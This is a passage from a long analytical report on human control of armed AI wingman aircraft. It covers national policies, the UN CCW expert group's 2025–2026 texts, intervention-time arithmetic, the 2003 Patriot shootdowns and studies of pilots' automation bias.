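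At the end of 2025 the three governments had not agreed to begin the next phase of FCAS, in which industry would build and fly a demonstrator, because Dassault and Airbus were arguing over who would lead the fighter work. The argument also matters for human control, because a shared drone would force France and Germany to agree on what its software may do by itself, while separate drones would let each country apply its own rules.

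### Australia and Japan

Australia describes human control of weapons as a system with many layers. In a 2019 paper for the UN talks, it listed legal reviews, design, testing, training, rules of engagement and commanders' orders as parts of that control. On this view, the operator in the radar aircraft who authorized the shot in the MQ-28 missile test would be one layer among many.

The 2019 paper fairly describes how armed forces work and gives proper weight to decisions that people make long before a flight. It is less useful as a standard because it does not rank the layers or identify any that must never fail. If the operator's screen froze and the drone fired without authorization, defenders of the system could still point to all the layers that had worked.

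Japan has set out the clearest procedure, in guidelines its defence ministry issued in June 2025 for research and development of equipment that uses AI. Officials first sort each project by risk, according to how far the AI's output affects the use of destructive force. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review and a technical review. A project to build a lethal weapon that works with no human involvement would fail the legal and policy review. In the technical review, officials check, among other things, whether operators can understand and control the system.

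An armed wingman would almost certainly count as high risk, so Japanese officials could stop a bad design before anyone built it. But the criteria mostly require judgment, and a reviewer who thought a button on the display gave humans enough control could approve the wingman. The guidelines also concentrate on equipment that Japan develops, so there is some doubt about whether they cover aircraft it might buy from abroad.

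### China's narrow definition

Chinese officials often call for military AI to be "controllable". China's 2022 paper for the UN talks partly clarifies this term by dividing autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous, but people must always control it and be able to suspend it at any time.

The paper lists five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon: it carries enough force to kill, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of the conditions or the target, and learns by itself in ways that exceed what people expected. China appears to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five. Hardly any military would want such a weapon. On that reading, a drone that hunted for its own targets but could be ordered back would not be unacceptable.

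China's standard for acceptable weapons is much more demanding, at least on paper. If an enemy jams the link to a drone, nobody can suspend the drone, so it no longer meets the standard. Many weapons therefore fall between China's two categories. Nothing public shows how China applies either category to its own aircraft, such as the GJ-11.

| Country or alliance | Who must decide | When | Could an aircraft fail a test? |
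|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Someone who supervises the weapon or sets its limits | During the attack or before the mission | Reviewers can check the risk assessment, but there is no minimum standard for the human decision |
| NATO | Left to members, but people must be able to disengage or deactivate the system | When it shows unintended behaviour | Testers can try the stop command, but there is no time limit |
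| France | The commander who sets the framework | Mainly before the mission | Yes, if its software can change its own limits |
| Germany | A person, according to officials' statements on FCAS | Not specified | No public test |
| Australia | Many people, from designers to commanders | Throughout the weapon's life | It could fail a legal review or a trial, but there is no single test of control |
| Japan | Officials who review the project, then an operator | During development, then in use | Yes, in a staged review with mostly qualitative criteria |
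| China | Someone able to suspend the weapon | At any time | In principle, if people cannot stop it |

None of these policies clearly requires a person to approve every shot. Most would allow all three orders to a wingman that were considered under the American rules, including the order to attack any bomber it finds.

### From principles to a draft text

Governments have tried to agree on common rules through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties decided in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

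In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. According to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, the group affirmed that the law of armed conflict still applies and that people must remain responsible for decisions about using these weapons. It also accepted that people and machines can interact in various ways and at various stages of a weapon's life. Every policy in the table is compatible with that.

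From 2024 the group worked on a more specific draft, which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law. It then lists measures that governments should take to provide that judgement and control.

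Under the draft, a commander who orders a wingman to attack any enemy bomber it finds should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks the wingman can make by itself. An order to attack bombers inside a set box of airspace for 20 minutes, with at most two missiles, would probably be specific enough. A person should also assess the legal obligations, including the likely effects of how the software identifies and selects targets.

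Under the draft, the wingman should not be able to change these limits significantly without a person, for example by learning during the mission. People should be able to deactivate it "in a timely manner", or it should be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself. The draft joins these options with "and/or", so a wingman that nobody could reach because of jamming might comply if a timer switched its weapons off after 20 minutes, even though it could shoot down the wrong aircraft before then.

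The draft also says governments should give the people who supervise the aircraft displays they can understand, train them in what the software can and cannot do, and test the software in realistic simulations. It says governments should also reduce automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A display that showed only a track, the word "hostile" and a button would be hard to defend under these provisions. But the draft does not require a person to approve each shot, and it sets no minimum time for a decision.

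### The September 2026 report

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator, resulting in loss of life.

The important word is "capable". Before the adoption, the chair stated for the record that a system's capability matters, regardless of its primary function or the purpose of its design, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Under American policy, by contrast, a weapon can be classed as semi-autonomous because of how the military intends to use it. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft could therefore be semi-autonomous under American policy and a lethal autonomous weapon under the Geneva definition, if its software could choose targets and only its operators'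 orders prevented it from doing so.

The paragraph has an exception for attacks on a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that this means a group, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. The exception does not apply if people name only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it. It would therefore cover an attack on four bombers that the pilot picked out, but not a hunt for any bomber in an area. The chair's definition is very close to the American definition of a target group.

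It is less clear whether paragraph 25 covers a wingman that can find and attack targets by itself when it attacks a formation that a pilot chose. Its capability brings it within the paragraph, but the exception seems to exclude it. The chair said only that the two sentences should be read together and consistently.

At the meeting on 31 August, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Bangladesh argued for moving one word so that the text would read "a group of specific targets", because this would make clear that a person had determined every target in the group. Panama and Colombia supported the change, which the Red Cross had also suggested. South Korea agreed with the chair that the change was unnecessary.

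This seemingly minor change would settle one of the cases that the American directive leaves open. A transport aircraft that joins an approved formation late is arguably part of the group, but it is plainly not one of the specific targets the pilot chose. Ireland raised the related problem that an operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels.

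The words "operating together" cause a different difficulty. They replace a requirement in earlier drafts that the parts of a weapon be "functionally integrated". The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording could cover a much looser network, in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and whichever weapon is best placed attacks it. It might be impossible to list the parts of such a weapon in advance.

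The Australian MQ-28 test used a somewhat similar arrangement, in which the drone fired at a track supplied by a crewed fighter. If the same network could work without a person, the fighter's radar might count as a component of an autonomous weapon. Governments that are party to Additional Protocol I have to review the legality of new weapons, and Sari points out that they might then have to review sensors that are not weapons. This would be a lot of work, but it would also mean that lawyers examine the sensors, where a false track is likely to start.

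### What the final text lost

The final report still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch (2026) lists provisions that disappeared after Russia, the United States and certain other states insisted on changes. These included references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text now covers only the law of war, while earlier versions covered all international law.

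The loss of explainability and traceability would probably matter most for a wingman. Pilots need to know the software's reasons to check its labels, and investigators who can trace a decision can find out whether the pilot had a fair chance to catch the mistake. The chair seems to have expected trouble over this passage. On 3 September, according to another United Nations transcript, the chair noted that some delegations did not think terms in that part of the draft had an agreed meaning in the law of war. The objection has some force, since engineers do not fully agree on what "explainable" means either, but it would have been an argument for defining the terms.

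Cutting the design and development stages is also a loss, because engineers decide years before an attack whether a pilot will be able to cancel it. National rules such as Directive 3000.09 and JSP 936 still cover these stages, but each applies only to the government that issued it, and that government can withdraw it.

The narrower legal scope matters for fighter aircraft because many interceptions happen in peacetime, when fighters go up to look at an aircraft that has strayed or stopped answering its radio. The law of war usually does not apply then. The main protection for airliners in flight comes from civil aviation law, which the final text leaves out.

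Turkey, whose Kizilelma has already shot at a target drone, joined the consensus with reservations. It stated that the references to human control create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control at every stage. It also read one provision as allowing autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits a person has authorized beforehand. Like the American exemptions for defensive weapons, this reading might cover shooting down an enemy fighter as well as a missile.

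### What the Red Cross wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the law of war, considers the group's draft a good basis for a treaty but wants two more rules. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. It would also restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships.

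The ban on targeting people is meant to address the difficulty of telling an active combatant from a civilian, or from a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. It would probably not protect a fighter pilot, because an AI wingman that recognises enemy aircraft by their shape or radar signature targets an object, even though the attack is likely to kill the pilot.

The restriction to military objects would affect air combat more directly. An enemy bomber is military by nature, but an airliner borrowed by the enemy to carry troops would be a military objective only because of its use, and it could return to carrying civilians the next day. A person could still lawfully decide to attack the airliner while it was carrying troops, but an autonomous wingman could not. The rule would therefore leave the easier cases to software and keep people in charge of those where the facts change quickly. It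 would do less to prevent attacks caused by misidentification, because a wingman that mistook an airliner for a bomber would classify it as a permitted target.

Earlier drafts contained a similar restriction, and the ICRC criticised its removal. The final report could have included it without limiting air forces much, because their main targets in the air are military aircraft and missiles.

### The conference that ended with "elaborate"

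The expert group could only make recommendations. The CCW's parties had to decide what to do with them at a review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026. Supporters of a treaty wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave Stop Killer Robots' count halfway through the conference. According to JURIST, the count covered governments that either supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

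*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On the last night, the planned "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the proposal still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed.

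The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

The Swiss have a small point. The group's previous mandate, quoted in a report by the United Nations (2025), was to "consider and formulate" a set of elements, and now the group has to produce an instrument. But Russia, the United States or any other party can still stop the instrument from becoming binding. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly had called for the elements to be finished "with a view to future negotiations", but the conference did not reach that stage.

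### The case for a treaty and the case against

Supporters argue that the existing law of war was not written for machines that make targeting decisions. Austria told a preparatory meeting in September that, without common rules, each government would interpret the law in its own way, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The table above is decent evidence for this, since the same wingman could be acceptable to France, subject to senior review in the United States and between two categories in China.

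Bangladesh said that arms control is rarely an act of goodwill, and that governments accept limits when these serve their security better than the weapons would. It wanted to negotiate before new technology made the agreement reached so far obsolete. The security argument is strongest for countries that expect to face autonomous aircraft without owning any.

Russia replied at the September meeting that the law of war already applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for more bans. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each government to decide its form. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. According to JURIST, the United States preferred voluntary standards. Turkey was concerned about legitimate research and industry, and did not want any text to require companies to share source code or training data.

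The claim about reducing harm is more plausible for air combat than for fighting in a city. Over open sea there may be no civilians nearby, and a good sensor might distinguish a bomber from an airliner more reliably than a frightened crew. The claim that existing law is enough is weaker. The duty of precaution does not specify how quickly an AI wingman must respond to an order to stop, or whether it should hold fire when its communications link fails.

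The engineer would not find the answer in the expert group's text either. If governments turned it into a binding treaty, an air force could probably still send an AI wingman to hunt for bombers, provided that people had set suitable limits and could expect the results to be lawful. The treaty would add an international obligation to meet those conditions.

Løvold, who favours binding rules, concludes that governments will have to pursue them outside the CCW. After the CCW produced only partial limits on landmines in 1996, a group of governments negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside it and signed the ban the next year. The United States, Russia and China never joined. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be much stricter than anything that needs Russian consent, but it would bind only the governments that joined. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New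 Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol in November, but none of them is known to have fired an air-to-air missile from an uncrewed jet.

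## Whether a person has the time, the data link and the understanding to intervene

None of these national policies or the UN texts sets a time limit, in seconds, within which a person must be able to stop an AI wingman. An engineer can estimate one from the speed of the fight, the delay on the data link and the time a person needs to think. Researchers have tested the separate question of whether the person then decides well, using cadets, fighter pilots and thousands of members of the public.

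### The intervention margin

The intervention margin is the time left before an attack becomes irreversible, minus the time that a person and the data link need to stop it:

M = T − (L + D),

where T is the time left, L is the delay on the link and D is the time the person takes to decide. If M is negative, even a perfect decision arrives too late.

In this illustrative example, two hypothetical aircraft are closing at 600 metres per second. They will meet in 100 seconds if they are 60 kilometres apart, and in 5 seconds if they are 3 kilometres apart. If the data link takes 2 seconds and a considered decision takes 15, a person's decision would take effect 83 seconds before the aircraft meet in the first case and 12 seconds after in the second.

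A pilot with several wingmen has less time for each. If four of them request permission at once and the pilot considers each request for 15 seconds, the last one gets an answer after 4 × 15 + 2 = 62 seconds. The pilot could shorten the queue by approving an attack on a whole formation, but then a single mistake could affect four aircraft.

When the margin is negative, a wingman that needs permission to fire misses its chance, while one that fires unless someone objects carries out an attack that nobody could have stopped.

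The 15-second figure is the least certain, since a pilot who already knows the track may need far less time. Cancelling an attack can also take less thought than ordering one, because a pilot can cancel without first resolving their doubts. If cancelling takes 3 seconds of thought, the margin at 3 kilometres rises to zero, which is still too little to rely on.

### Counting the missile's flight

So far the deadline has been the moment when the aircraft meet, but a wingman with a long-range missile would fire much earlier. Suppose the aircraft start 60 kilometres apart and the wingman plans to fire at 30 kilometres, which they reach after 50 seconds. If nobody can recall the missile, the deadline becomes the launch, and the margin falls from 83 seconds to 33. The pilot then has time to answer at most three wingmen.

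If the pilot can destroy the missile in flight, its flight time gives the pilot longer to intervene. A shot from about 30 kilometres took at least 28 seconds in Sun and Tan's simulator. Adding 28 seconds extends the deadline to 78 seconds and increases the margin to 61.

| Illustrative case, starting at 60 kilometres | Time left (seconds) | Time needed (seconds) | Margin (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
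| One request, deadline when the aircraft meet | 100 | 17 | 83 |
| Last of four requests, same deadline | 100 | 62 | 38 |
| One request, missile launched at 30 kilometres | 50 | 17 | 33 |
| Last of four requests, same launch | 50 | 62 | −12 |
| One request, missile that the pilot can destroy in flight | 78 | 17 | 61 |

The calculation starts again whenever the facts change. Suppose the pilot approves the shot early, and ten seconds before launch a controller reports that the target is an airliner. A considered decision would come 7 seconds too late. A quick cancellation would arrive with 5 seconds to spare, if the pilot heard the report and knew which wingman it concerned.

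Waiting for approval also has a military disadvantage. In 17 seconds the two aircraft come about 10 kilometres closer, and the enemy may fire first. This disadvantage applies only if the wingman requests approval at the last moment. If it requests permission at 60 kilometres to fire at 30, it can receive the answer before it needs to fire.

### When the link fails

Jamming makes the delay on the link unpredictable. If each attempt to send a message takes 2 seconds and only one in four gets through, contact takes 8 seconds on average. But about 24% of the time, the first five attempts would all fail and the pilot would still have no contact after 10 seconds. The time available to intervene must be long enough to absorb such delays. Real jamming may also block every attempt for minutes.

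Once the wingman loses its data link, it can only follow instructions that people gave it earlier. American policy no longer specifies what those instructions should be. The main options are to hold fire, return to base or continue under the permission it already has.

If the wingman loses its data link, holding fire best protects against attacking the wrong aircraft, but it gives the enemy a reason to jam the link, and the wingman may still need to evade missiles or shoot them down.

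An automatic return to base can also go wrong. In August 2021 a workstation froze in the ground station of an RQ-4B, a large American surveillance drone, and the aircraft headed home on a preprogrammed route. According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released*, it did not descend as planned because the pilot on the ground had failed to disconnect the station from it in time. It crashed in a field in North Dakota. The fallback still depended on a person acting correctly. An armed wingman would also have to pass friendly air defences on its way home, possibly with no one able to identify it to their crews.

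An aircraft can technically continue its mission without a data link. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for managing complex operations, cites trials in DARPA's CODE programme in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, sometimes with communications offline and GPS unavailable. Continuing is much riskier if the pilot's order was to attack any bomber in an area, because nobody can tell the software that a friendly bomber has just arrived.

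An air force can combine these options. A wingman that lost contact could still finish an attack a pilot had already ordered if it launched its weapon within 30 seconds. After that, it would hold fire and fly home. The time limit matters because the pilot's order was based on information that keeps getting older.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of this kind of permission involve ground-based weapons. The Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks the mode made sense for Safeguard. Patriot operates at lower altitudes,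 where many more objects can be mistaken for a missile.

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew shot it down, killing both people aboard. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had delayed firing, the aircraft's changing flight path would probably have led to a different classification.

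The Patriot crew lacked information more than time. The Tornado did not answer the battery's encrypted identification signal, most likely because a power failure had disabled its transponder without the aircrew knowing. The battery had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted signal that coalition aircraft also used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew talked to headquarters through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

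The battery's crew had a poor link and acted under standing rules that already allowed it to fire in self-defence. American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that the US military's investigation concluded the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The British inquiry listed the same rules among the causes of the accident.

After this, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that someone could recheck a target before firing. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

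Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who did not. Hawley considers that judgement hindsight and doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that it had fired at an aircraft. The safeguard gave people extra time, but the officer did not realise that the order would start an attack. A pilot commanding an AI wingman could make a similar mistake if a command such as "arm" or "ready" did more in one software mode than in another.

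The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that real targets were rare. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have classified more than 99.9% of friendly flights correctly, but about half of its alarms would have been false. A high accuracy figure can therefore give pilots too much confidence in each alarm.

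The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over what the system did, which would also have required better training. The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

Hawley is more pessimistic about people who monitor automatic weapons. A general asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that they mostly can't, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. These doubts apply mainly to people who watch and wait to step in, which is a reason to prefer a wingman that must ask its pilot for approval over one that acts unless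 its pilot vetoes it. However, a pilot who has approved fifty good requests may pay little attention to the next one.

### Automation bias

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both in 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

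Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a partly obscured picture belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually received advice, which they were told came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. When told the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most.

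A little knowledge seems to have made people more willing to follow the machine, though the differences are modest. Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, because it includes people who correctly accepted good advice. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were similar in age and education. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because they are shares of all trials, including those where the advice was correct. When the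 advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, based on a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores and other differences.

This is encouraging, but a pilot who accepted one wrong label in twelve would still be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' better results, but accept that they cannot prove it. Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, switching in 8.5% of trials when it had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it was still being tested.

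The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the number of trials suggests that it includes cases where the advice matched the person's first answer and there was nothing to change. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four ninths of all rounds came with AI advice, so there should be about 524 easier rounds with advice. The paper counts 516 trials, far more than if it had left out the cases of agreement.

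Algorithm aversion can still cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

The comparison of bias leaves out the harder rounds, in which the picture completely hid one of the aircraft's identifying features and nobody could be sure of the answer. Those rounds most resemble a request from a wingman beyond visual range, where the pilot often cannot check the label independently. The participants in these experiments also did not have to fly an aircraft or evade enemy fire.

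### Pilots with four wingmen

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, used a task closer to the real job. They put 28 people, half of them military pilots with an average of about 1,600 flight hours, in an F-16 simulator with a tablet for directing four drones. In each of four missions, participants had up to 15 minutes to find enemy air-defence sites among decoys. The software combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score for each of five possible targets, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could also check the individual drones' data themselves.

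The experimenters controlled whether the scores were right. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.82 in the two missions where the recommendations were good or started out good, and 2.37 in the two where they were bad or started out bad. Participants also followed fewer recommendations in the latter two missions, so they noticed at least some of the problems. But they identified targets less accurately in those missions, which suggests that being able to check the data did not fully protect them from bad recommendations.

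The timing of the errors affected people's trust. In one mission the first three recommendations were good and the last two were bad, yet average trust stayed close to its level in the mission where all five were good. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early performance anchored people's trust. This would be a serious problem if a wingman's sensors worked well until an enemy began to deceive them.

After each decision, participants received a report on whether they had been right, an advantage a real pilot might not have. A pilot whose distant target disappears from radar may never find out. The study also provides little evidence about overload. Scielzo and Lin think its extra task, steering around hostile boats, may have been too easy. Higher reported workload was associated with worse performance in only one mission. Both researchers work for CAE, which sells training and simulation.

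In another simulation, fighter pilots monitored four drones for faults and chose one for a strike. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports that including an unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust. This is useful if it means they kept using the drones that worked, but it would be worrying if they also kept trusting the faulty one.

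DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which ran the X-62A's dogfights, has used real aircraft to study pilots' trust in autonomous software. A pilot in such a dogfight has to monitor the software flying the aircraft while doing other work. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes flights, partly funded by the programme, in which pilots did combat tasks while autonomous agents appeared to control their aircraft. The researchers measured eye and head movements, workload, performance and trust. Performance and trust rose and mental workload fell when pilots had a system that helped them divide their attention.

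More trust is an improvement only if the software deserves it. Slides published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, suggest measuring trust through pulse, eye movements and how often pilots take over control. The X-62A's safety pilots never took over during its dogfights, which could mean that they trusted the software, that it flew well, or both. All of this concerns trust in how software flies, and a pilot who rightly trusts it to fly a turn might still need to question how it has labelled a target.

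Nobody has established how many armed wingmen one pilot can supervise. *GURU* cites DARPA field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different types, though the person's workload repeatedly crossed a threshold for overload. That total is weak evidence about supervising armed aircraft, because a person can supervise a hundred robots that rarely need help more easily than four that all request permission to fire at the same moment.

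### Checking uses up the time that software saves

Some of the time pressure comes from commanders. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes an inherent shortage of time from an induced one. Officials who receive a warning of nuclear attack are inherently short of time, because the missiles may land in less than 30 minutes. The shortage is induced when superiors expect people to approve targets as fast as software can generate them.

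Their example of induced shortage is Lavender, software that Israel reportedly used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. They repeat press reports that one officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. Kahn and colleagues think such reports were probably incorrect, citing later reporting that attributed the way the system was used to commanders' rules on how much confidence they required. Lavender is therefore weak evidence about how long people took to decide. But the mechanism is plausible, since a pilot whose squadron counted missed shots but not declined requests would also feel pressure to say yes.

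Amoroso and colleagues also argue that checking the software's output may take up any time it saves. An article in Ethik und Militär, a German journal of military ethics, makes the same point about a demonstrator built for FCAS, the European fighter programme. In one scenario, the display labels a vehicle as a Russian air-defence system with 83% probability, highlights what it identifies as the radar and the cannon, and offers buttons for further investigation. The article argues that operators lose most of the speed advantage if they investigate every target, and have to trust the software if they don't.

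This dilemma is real but less strict than the article suggests. Operators can check more carefully when the evidence is weak or a mistake would be especially bad. The software may also save much more time than checking takes. According to Kahn and colleagues, the American Maven system reportedly got targeting information to senior commanders in minutes during the 2026 war with Iran, rather than the hours or days it used to take. A commander who saves an hour can use five minutes of it to look into doubts, but a wingman's pilot who saves ten seconds has much less time to do so.

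### Does combat speed make human approval impossible?

In close combat, a person who has to answer over a data link often has too little time to intervene. At 3 kilometres, even a pilot who decided instantly would have only 3 seconds left after the link delay in the example, and the chance to fire a gun may be shorter than that. A pilot in the cockpit, as in the Gripen tests, avoids the delay but may still have to react before thinking.

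Self-defence against missiles also usually happens too fast for a person to intervene. Hawley accepts that ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to direct each step of an interception, and that people could not cope with a large salvo. The same reasoning supports letting an AI wingman shoot down a missile heading for its leader. But an engagement can be called self-defence and still leave time for a person to intervene. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, although it believed it was defending itself.

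The Air Force's response to the two shootdowns shows the opposite risk. It barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that getting permission often takes too long against ballistic missiles, and that the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody learned how much harm the rule would have done.

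The claim that human approval is impossible is weakest for a planned attack at long range. In the example, the pilot has 33 seconds to spare even if nobody can recall the missile. A faster closing speed, a longer-range missile or a late detection would shrink that margin, but the problem would then be a particular combination of distance and equipment, and an air force that says approval is impossible should be able to show which combination it means.

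Having time does not guarantee a good decision. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq after flying close enough to look at them. The War Zone's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare* reports that the investigation found many human and technical failures. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes authorising fire in Afghanistan when every available source pointed to the same wrong conclusion. Two American soldiers were wounded.

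Ramos wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat, but thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. That is plausible over an empty sea, but less so in airspace as crowded as Kuwait's was in 2003.

The usual answer to the problem of speed is for people to give permission earlier and within limits, as in Devitt's advance control directives. For example, a pilot could approve an attack on one particular aircraft at 60 kilometres. The permission would expire after 60 seconds, and the pilot could cancel it sooner if the data link still worked. The wingman could then fire at the best moment without asking again. This would preserve most of the value of human approval, because a person would have had time to think before choosing the target.

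Permission given in advance works less well as its limits get wider or the facts change faster. The Patriot crew also had permission within limits, but those limits covered a broad category of missile and relied on identification checks that a friendly aircraft could fail. Permission to attack one specific aircraft is narrower, but in close combat it helps only if the wingman can still tell that aircraft from the others after they merge.

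## How human control could be measured

An air force could test whether its pilots really control an AI wingman before sending them into combat. For example, testers could put pilots in a simulator, have the wingman request permission to attack an airliner, and count how many pilots refuse. Armed forces have not agreed on such a test, but researchers have worked out much of what it would need to cover, and some have tried parts of it with soldiers and pilots.

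### Four properties to look for

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) starts from the tracking and tracing conditions of Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven and derives four properties that engineers can work on. Its examples are self-driving cars and software that screens job applicants, but the properties also apply to AI wingmen.

The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain" that the system must stay inside. Car makers already define the roads and weather in which their software can drive, and a moral domain also specifies where the system ought to operate. A wingman may be able to fight anywhere within range of its base, but its moral domain might exclude airspace that airliners use. Engineers could enforce that limit with a geofence, a map boundary that the software will not cross. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that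 moral boundaries will stay blurred, because people disagree about them and because many things that matter morally have no natural unit.

Second, the people and the software need compatible models of the situation, the task and each other's abilities. In a car, the dangerous mismatch is over whether the driver or the software is driving. In the second Patriot shootdown, the mismatch was over what an order to bring the launchers to ready would do.

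The third property is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability, which includes having enough time and the right tools. If a pilot has the final say over four wingmen but has time to follow only two, the pilot's authority exceeds their ability, and it would be unfair to hold them responsible for all four.

The fourth property is a set of explicit links between the software's actions and human decisions. Anyone who makes a decision with moral implications should know at the time that they are responsible for it. After an attack, investigators should be able to identify the human decisions that led to it, so designers, commanders and pilots all have to leave records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this property may be stricter than the original tracing condition.

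They think a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that a system with all four might still not be. Each property comes in degrees, and they think deciding how much is enough generally takes "a thorough qualitative and situated analysis". They did not test the properties with operators, and they leave the choice of metrics to each project. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, has since proposed a framework meant for any autonomous system, which makes it too general to specify how many seconds a fighter pilot needs.

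### Trials with soldiers and pilots

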